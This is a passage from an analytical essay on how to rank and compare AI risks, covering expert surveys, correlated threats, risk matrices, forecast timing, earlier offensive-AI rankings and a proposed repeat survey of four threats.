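In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities ranked just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks for chance of catastrophe. If the sampling errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the published intervals imply only about a 55% chance that this order would have held if the researchers had surveyed every similar expert. The chance that dangerous capabilities would have stayed ahead is about 81% for power centralisation and over 99% for false information. The results are therefore precise enough to rank the first of the study's five most severe risks above the fifth, but not above the second.

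### Threats that share a cause

Each run of a simulation should use a single value for any input that affects several threats, such as the pace of AI progress. Otherwise some runs will combine fast progress in AI hacking with slow progress in everything else, and the simulation will treat linked threats as independent.

If the 18 risks that the Delphi experts put at 10% or more were independent, and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

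1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion. They did not ask about the joint probability, and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of very rapid AI progress. If it happens, each risk has a 42% chance of causing catastrophe, and otherwise 2%. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the combined results are very different:

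| How the 18 risks are related | At least one catastrophe | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 3% |
| Partly driven by rapid AI progress | 44% | 19% |
| All happen or none do | 10% | 10% |

The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every row. Linking the risks makes it more likely both that no catastrophe happens and that many happen together. Expected harm is also the same in all three cases, unless simultaneous disasters make each other worse, for example by overwhelming hospitals or emergency services.

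AI links several dangers that governments usually list separately. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* connects AI to fraud, organised crime, cyberattacks, disinformation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A measure aimed at the common cause can therefore be worth more than one aimed at the largest threat. In the two-threat example, cutting both ten-year totals by 5% would save $24 billion, while cutting only threat B's total by 8% would save $22.4 billion. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards built into an AI model could in principle reduce many risks at once.

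### Likelihood-impact matrices

Governments usually rank national risks by placing each one in a grid according to its likelihood and impact levels, without adding up expected harm. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a five-by-five matrix for disasters and attacks, an approach that the Australian stress test borrowed. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact levels run from "minor" to "catastrophic" and reflect the most severe consequences in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. For instance, a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

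Officials estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because these can change much faster. A cyberattack and an industrial accident that each had a 4% chance within their own period would both fall in the 1–5% band. At a constant hazard rate, however, the cyberattack would have a 9.7% chance over five years, which would put it in the band above.

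*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can also end up in the same cell. For example, if a cell covers probabilities of 5–25% and losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, a risk in it could have an expected loss anywhere from $50 million to $2.5 billion.

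A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. For example, a 6% chance of losing $1.5 billion and a 4% chance of losing $9 billion might have the same impact level, while the first has a higher likelihood level. The matrix would then rank the first risk higher, even though its expected loss is $90 million and the second's is $360 million. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses an example from Cox in which a US military standard reverses the order of two environmental hazards in this way.

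Cox found that the errors are worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Matrices can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI threats seem to follow roughly this pattern, ranging from frequent, milder harms such as fraud to rare, severe ones such as loss of control.

Wide bands have a purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition of the register, explains that non-linear scales allow very large differences to fit on one chart. The matrix is also meant to help people prepare for emergencies, and a water company can plan for power cuts without knowing the expected loss to the nearest billion. Cox's objection is much stronger when officials use the cells to divide a budget.

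AI itself has no cell in the British matrix. The government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a continuous challenge like climate change, and considers probabilistic assessment less effective for such risks. It assesses them separately and requires officials to show how these risks make sudden emergencies worse. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in an answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate AI risk register. Readers can therefore use the public matrix to compare a cyberattack with a flood, but not to compare either with loss of control.

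### Separate rankings for two years and ten

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked people in business, government, academia and elsewhere to rate global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk in the survey.

| Risk | Place over two years | Place over ten years |
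|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |

AI rises through this list much as threat B overtakes threat A, but possibly for a different reason. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as relatively distant or as part of other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, respondents have counted some of AI's present harm under other headings, and its 30th place understates that harm.

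The ranks also don't show how far apart the risks are. A rise of 25 places could reflect a large increase in perceived severity, or a small one if many risks had similar scores. AI ranks 8th for 2026, higher than its rank for the following two years, but the 2026 ranking comes from a different question. Respondents picked the one risk they considered most important, and only 4% picked AI.

Even so, publishing two lists is better than publishing one, because a single list would have to place AI either near the top or near the bottom, and neither position would match what respondents believe. The severity and likelihood chart in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, by contrast, has no time axis.

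### Four kinds of response

The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 sorts situations by how to respond to them instead of ranking them. It uses two scales. *Urgency* combines the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. *Potential consequences* combine how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

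| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Respond quickly and contain the harm |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review periodically |

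An impersonation scam would usually belong in the first row, where platforms and banks can share warnings and help victims. Effects on employment belong in the second. The report cites a Bank of Korea study in which employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, but the study could not isolate AI's effect, which is a good reason to monitor employment. For advances that could lead to superintelligence, the report especially emphasizes safeguards before deployment.

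The scheme has a practical advantage over a ranking, since a government can run a fraud hotline and require tests of dangerous capabilities at the same time. It also allows one threat to appear in several rows, because a cyberattack on a shop and one on a national power grid may use the same AI system but call for different preparations.

However, the report sets no numerical thresholds, and urgency combines present harm with the time left to act. Threat B does no harm for three years, so it could be urgent only if there is little time left to intervene. Two analysts who agree on B's probability, severity and onset could still put it in different rows if they disagree about how long a defence takes to build. The scheme also does not specify how much money each row should get.

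### The largest threat and the best one to work on

Deciding where to spend money requires estimating how much harm a measure would prevent and what would be lost by waiting. The harm prevented depends on *tractability*, or how much progress a given effort can make.

Suppose a ministry facing threats A and B can start one programme now and the other in two years. A's programme takes a year to set up and prevents 10% of A's losses, or $2 billion a year. B's programme takes three years to set up and cuts the yearly chance of B from 2% to 1%, which saves an expected $20 billion a year once the danger begins.

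- If B's programme starts now, it is ready when the danger begins. A's programme starts two years late, which costs $4 billion.
- If A's programme starts now, B's is ready two years after the danger begins, which costs $40 billion.

The ministry should start with B, even though A is the larger threat over the next five years. But if B's defence took only one year to build, the ministry could start with A and still have B's defence ready in time. The order depends on B's preparation time, which the formula for expected harm does not include.

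McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes *state risks* from *step risks*. State risks, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them. Step risks are concentrated around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Protection against a state risk is useful whenever it arrives, because it lowers the risk in every later year, whereas protection against a step risk has to arrive before the event.

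McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on controlling such systems would lower this by about one percentage point. On these numbers, a one-year delay would reduce the total risk only if the other existential risks added less than one point in that year. Natural disasters add far less, about 0.0001% a year, though human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics might not. The one-point figure is very uncertain, and McAleese notes that research can have diminishing returns as people solve the easier problems first. Diminishing returns are a reason to split a budget among threats, since the first million dollars spent on a neglected threat may achieve more than the hundredth million spent on the largest.

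### Should harms already occurring come first?

Some people would rank present harms first regardless of the estimates. Grey and Segerie write that AI already does documented harm to thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, including through biased hiring, privacy violations and crashes. These people need help now. Governments can also check whether a measure against fraud worked and stop paying for it if it didn't, but they could spend money on a future threat for decades without learning whether the spending helped.

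When analysts rank many threats by uncertain estimates, some of the threats at the top are likely to have estimates that are too high. Threats that have never happened have the least certain estimates, so they are especially likely to reach the top by mistake. If there is a 50% chance that B's 2% is ten times too high, its expected yearly probability is 1.1%. B would then cost $22 billion a year in expectation and would take 33 years to overtake A.

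People who favour working on future catastrophes reply that next decade's victims will suffer as much as this year's. They also point to irreversibility. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers argue for this reason that improbable extreme scenarios should be prevented alongside addressing current harms. As for the statistical argument, estimates can also be too low. If B's yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 20%, the expected chance is 7.4%, and B overtakes A after about three and a half years.

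So the two sides need to settle whether estimates for unprecedented threats are more often too high or too low, but there is too little evidence to tell. The ministry may not need to know, because even if B's yearly chance is 1.1%, starting its programme two years late would have an expected cost of $22 billion, against $4 billion for A's. A should come first only if B's chance is below 0.2% a year.

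That conclusion assumes that B's programme would halve the danger, which is hard to establish for an event that has never happened. If the programme cut the danger by only a twentieth, the break-even chance would rise to 2%, and the ministry would have little reason to prefer one order over the other. The best argument for starting with present harms may therefore be that people know how to reduce them.

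## Why few studies compare severity and timing together

Ranking threats A and B took a severity and a yearly probability for each, and the numbers were invented. For real AI threats, hardly any published work gives severity and timing for more than one threat at a time. Existing work supplies some of the pieces (a dash marks an empty cell):

| Kind of work | Several threats compared | Severity measured | Probability given | Dates or yearly rates given | Observed data used | Updated regularly |
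|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk catalogues | Listed, not ranked | In words, in some | – | – | – | Some |
| Incident databases | Yes | In some | – | Past dates only | Yes | Yes |
| Causal models | One threat at a time | Yes | Yes | Yearly harm, but no calendar dates | Partly | – |
| Delphi studies | Yes | Yes | Yes | One five-year total | – | – |
| Forecasting tournaments and panels | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some |
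| Developers' safety frameworks | Listed, not ranked | In words | Rarely | – | Tests of models, not harm | Irregularly |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Described side by side | Mostly in words | – | – | Yes | Yearly |

No published study appears to fill a whole row. Governments may have fuller, unpublished comparisons. The British government, for example, has an AI risk register separate from its public matrix.

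Future dates are the information most often missing, and only the forecasters supply them. Verbal descriptions are a poor substitute. Grey and Segerie classify harms as imperceptible, endurable or crushing, using a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that doesn't cover timing. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks "growing but currently limited" and finds large-scale risks hard to rule out "in the near term", which one reader could take to mean six months and another five years.

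Two rows of the table are nearly full. The Delphi study lacks only yearly figures, loss records and repeat surveys. The LEAP panel gives dated probabilities for a major AI-driven disaster, but they cover all causes together, so they can't be used to rank threats.

The World Economic Forum's yearly survey also comes close to comparing severity and timing, since it ranks risks separately over two years and ten years. But it asks respondents only about severity, not probability, and "adverse outcomes of AI" is a single item among 33. A public wiki page dates AI threats individually, but according to its notes, the quantitative section is unfinished.

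### Earlier rankings

People have tried to rank AI threats since at least 2019. In February of that year, 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government met for two days at University College London to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Small groups wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on four grids, for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers, who published the results in 2020, gave each of 18 crimes a score:

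score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first, and forged art and music ranked last.

Each grid had one space at either end and four in the middle, so the groups had to spread the crimes out. The scores therefore rank the crimes but don't measure how much harm they would do, since sixteen trivial crimes would have filled a grid in the same pattern as sixteen catastrophic ones. The closest measure to timing was achievability, which took account of whether the technology was ready.

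Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, used similar criteria to rank 32 ways in which attackers could use AI. Their 22 experts, half of them academics, faced a survey of 204 questions. The experts rated each use from 1 to 7 for harm (H), the attacker's benefit from using AI (P), how easily the attacker could do so (A) and how easily a defender could stop it (D). After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated a threat score:

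T = H × ½(P + A) ÷ D

For example, invented ratings of 0.8 for harm, 0.8 for benefit, 0.6 for ease of use and 0.4 for ease of defence give a score of 1.4. Mirsky and colleagues counted anything above 1 as a significant threat, and 23 of the 32 uses qualified. Impersonation ranked first, followed by personalised scam messages and the theft of AI models.

The formula's likelihood term, ½(P + A) ÷ D, is 1.75 in this example, so it can't be a probability. The ranking can also depend on where the rating scale starts. Suppose one attack is rated 7 for harm, benefit and ease of use, and 4 for ease of defence, while another is rated 6 for harm, 4 for benefit and ease of use, and 2 for ease of defence. The original ratings give scores of 12.25 and 12, so the first attack ranks higher. The rescaled ratings give 2 and 2.5, so the second ranks higher.

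The lack of dates may have affected the answers too. Academics put all seven categories of attack above 1, but people from industry and government put three below 1. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that industry concentrates on the present while academics consider potential threats. If so, the two groups partly had different years in mind when they answered.

Some of the paper's predictions have proved more accurate than others. Mirsky and colleagues expected more scams using deepfakes, and Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, describe one in which an employee transferred $25.6 million after a video meeting where all the other participants were fake. They also thought AI was too immature for attacks without human supervision, a judgement that *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) quotes in its history of the field. But by January 2025, according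 to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI systems had found and exploited flaws in real open-source software on their own.

Mehra and colleagues knew of no attempt to quantify the threat from offensive AI other than the 2021 survey. Their method scores a single software flaw by how much effort an attacker would need to exploit it with AI. For each step of an attack, the analyst asks whether a suitable AI tool exists, then whether there are data to train one, then whether software could generate the data. The score runs from 0 for the least effort to 3 for the most, and the easiest step determines the total. The score helps a company decide which flaw to repair first, but it doesn't give a probability, an amount of harm or a date.

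Later work has gone either deep, like SaferAI's models of cybercrime, or wide, like the Delphi study.

Researchers doing this work describe the gap in similar terms. Saeri and colleagues write that earlier surveys assessed the risk from AI as an industry, but that few "have systematically compared the different AI risks". Murray and colleagues call quantitative modelling of AI risk "still in its infancy". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026 in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found limited research on how to measure these risks. Some of the studies they cite report scores with little or no explanation of where the scores came from. They add that historical data are sparse or absent, especially for unlikely but severe risks. Malcolm Murray and Marta Ziosi are both among the Delphi paper's many co-authors, so these three assessments are not independent.

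### Obstacles that money or reporting rules could reduce

Lack of data is the most common explanation, but it accounts for wide ranges better than for missing dates. The Delphi experts gave probabilities for risks with hardly any data, and they could have been just as unsure about each year separately. A more practical obstacle is the size of the questionnaire. With 24 risks, five levels of severity, two scenarios and five separate years, a full set of answers would have been

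24 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 1,200 numbers

instead of 240. Researchers therefore have to choose between many threats and much detail, unless they can pay for more of the experts' time or divide the questions among more people.

Fraud and chatbot harms are already under way. If reporting of both incidents and AI use were compulsory and followed a common format, analysts could turn counts of these harms into rates within a year or two.

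Incompatible categories are easier to fix. Chin calls the classification of catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective". Some authors divide them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, while others distinguish sudden catastrophes from those that accumulate. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers can't combine a probability for "misuse" with one for "cyber offence" unless they know how much of the misuse risk comes from cyber offence.

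Risk categories have converged somewhat since Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) released an early version of the AI Risk Repository. The Delphi study and MIT's incident tracker both use its classification, so analysts can match expert opinion on a category with the incidents in it. Regulators and companies would still have to translate their own categories, some of which are written into policy.

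A shortage of suitable experts is harder to overcome. Murray and colleagues tried using AI models to make estimates partly because few people understand both AI and a particular threat. Mirsky and colleagues say they had only 22 participants because such experts are busy and hard to reach, and they put their margin of error at about 20%. Halving that margin would take about four times as many participants, and it would still reflect only which experts happened to respond, not whether they were right.

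Specialisation distorts comparisons even in a large panel. The Delphi experts rated only the risks they knew, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. If cybersecurity specialists gave probabilities twice as high as environmental scientists did for equally likely events, cyberattacks would look twice as likely as they should relative to environmental risks. Researchers could check for this by asking everyone a few identical questions, preferably ones whose answers will be known within a year.

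Outside analysts also lack access to evidence that developers hold. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies publish too little detail about their safety tests and that assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. In some early audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and could veto publication of bad results. Reporting rules and independent funding could solve many of these problems.

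Some details should stay secret, such as which step of a biological attack an AI system makes easier, but publishing the probability of an attack would not reveal how to carry one out. Developers could show the details to a few vetted assessors under secure conditions and let them publish only the estimated harm per year. The assessors would need to be independent of the developer because the public would have to trust them.

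Companies have a legal reason to avoid precise numbers. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own safety frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Promising to act "as appropriate" is much less legally risky for a company than promising to keep the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss below 1%, which a court could test. Most of the twelve frameworks use wording like "as appropriate" for important decisions.

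Incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best competitor on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Requiring companies to publish numbers would therefore work better if somebody also funded research on how to produce them.

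### Obstacles that would remain

Researchers have no long record of AI catastrophes and no set of similar past events from which to estimate a rate for loss of control, and no amount of funding can provide either.

Some experts have principled reasons for not giving a number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money. Those are the main reasons people want a ranking. Publishing ranges and disagreements alongside any score would reduce the danger.

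Estimates also go out of date while researchers are writing them up. The Delphi results appeared seven months after the survey closed. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grew more than threefold in that time. Mirsky and colleagues posted their ranking in June 2021, but the journal version, *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, is dated January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

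It would help to publish faster and to separate what AI can do from when it will be able to do it. An estimate of the harm from a system that can complete a given attack stays useful if the system arrives two years early, because only the date has to change. Someone still has to revise the estimate whenever defences improve or criminals find a new method.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance if nobody acts, and a government programme would remove 80% of that chance. Suppose too that each percentage point in the published forecast makes the programme ten points more likely to go ahead. A forecast f that allows for its own effect would then satisfy

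f = 0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 10f), so f = 5.6%

A minister who took 5.6% as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate it by almost half. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two figures, 10% without the programme and 2% with it. But only one of those scenarios will happen, so nobody can check the other figure. Banks could test a fraud safeguard by introducing it in some regions first and comparing losses, but there is no equivalent test for a global catastrophe.

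This problem makes forecasts harder to check, but it doesn't seem to have stopped researchers from making them. The Delphi study gave separate figures with and without mitigations, and economists have long published forecasts that affect policy.

### The smallest study that would help

A useful first study could cover just four AI threats: fraud, attacks on critical infrastructure, biological attacks and loss of control. To avoid double counting, the first three would include only harm that people deliberately cause with AI, and the fourth only harm from AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

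Researchers would measure harm in dollars per year above the baseline. They would count each death at a stated value, such as $10 million, and repeat the calculation with $5 million and $20 million to see whether the threats' order changed. Experts would answer questions such as "What is the chance that AI adds at least $10 billion to worldwide harm from fraud in 2029, if nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards?"

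They would answer for four amounts ($1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion), three years (2027, 2029 and 2031) and two scenarios. One scenario would be business as usual and the other a specific list of safeguards, so that everyone had the same policies in mind. The full set is

4 threats × 4 amounts × 3 years × 2 scenarios = 96 numbers

Answering all 96 questions at two minutes each would take a little over three hours. Specialists could answer only the 24 on their own threat, while a group of forecasters answered the full set. Everyone would also predict a few figures due within a year, such as the FBI's next total for cybercrime losses, to show whether some groups tend to guess high.

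Regulators in other industries use yearly rates to set limits. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. To set a comparable limit for an AI threat, a regulator would need an estimate of its harm per year.

The researchers would repeat the survey every six months with the same wording, and sooner if AI systems passed a capability level chosen in advance. They would keep at least half of the panel from one round to the next, which would help them tell whether answers shifted because panelists changed their minds or because the panel had different members. They would publish each round's results within weeks, alongside the earlier results.

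An existing group could do this more cheaply than a new one. LEAP, for example, would mainly need to ask about each threat separately. After a year, researchers could compare the first results on fraud with recorded losses, although they would still have to estimate the share due to AI. Dollar figures would be a poor measure of power concentration or discrimination, so those threats would need a separate study with a different scale.
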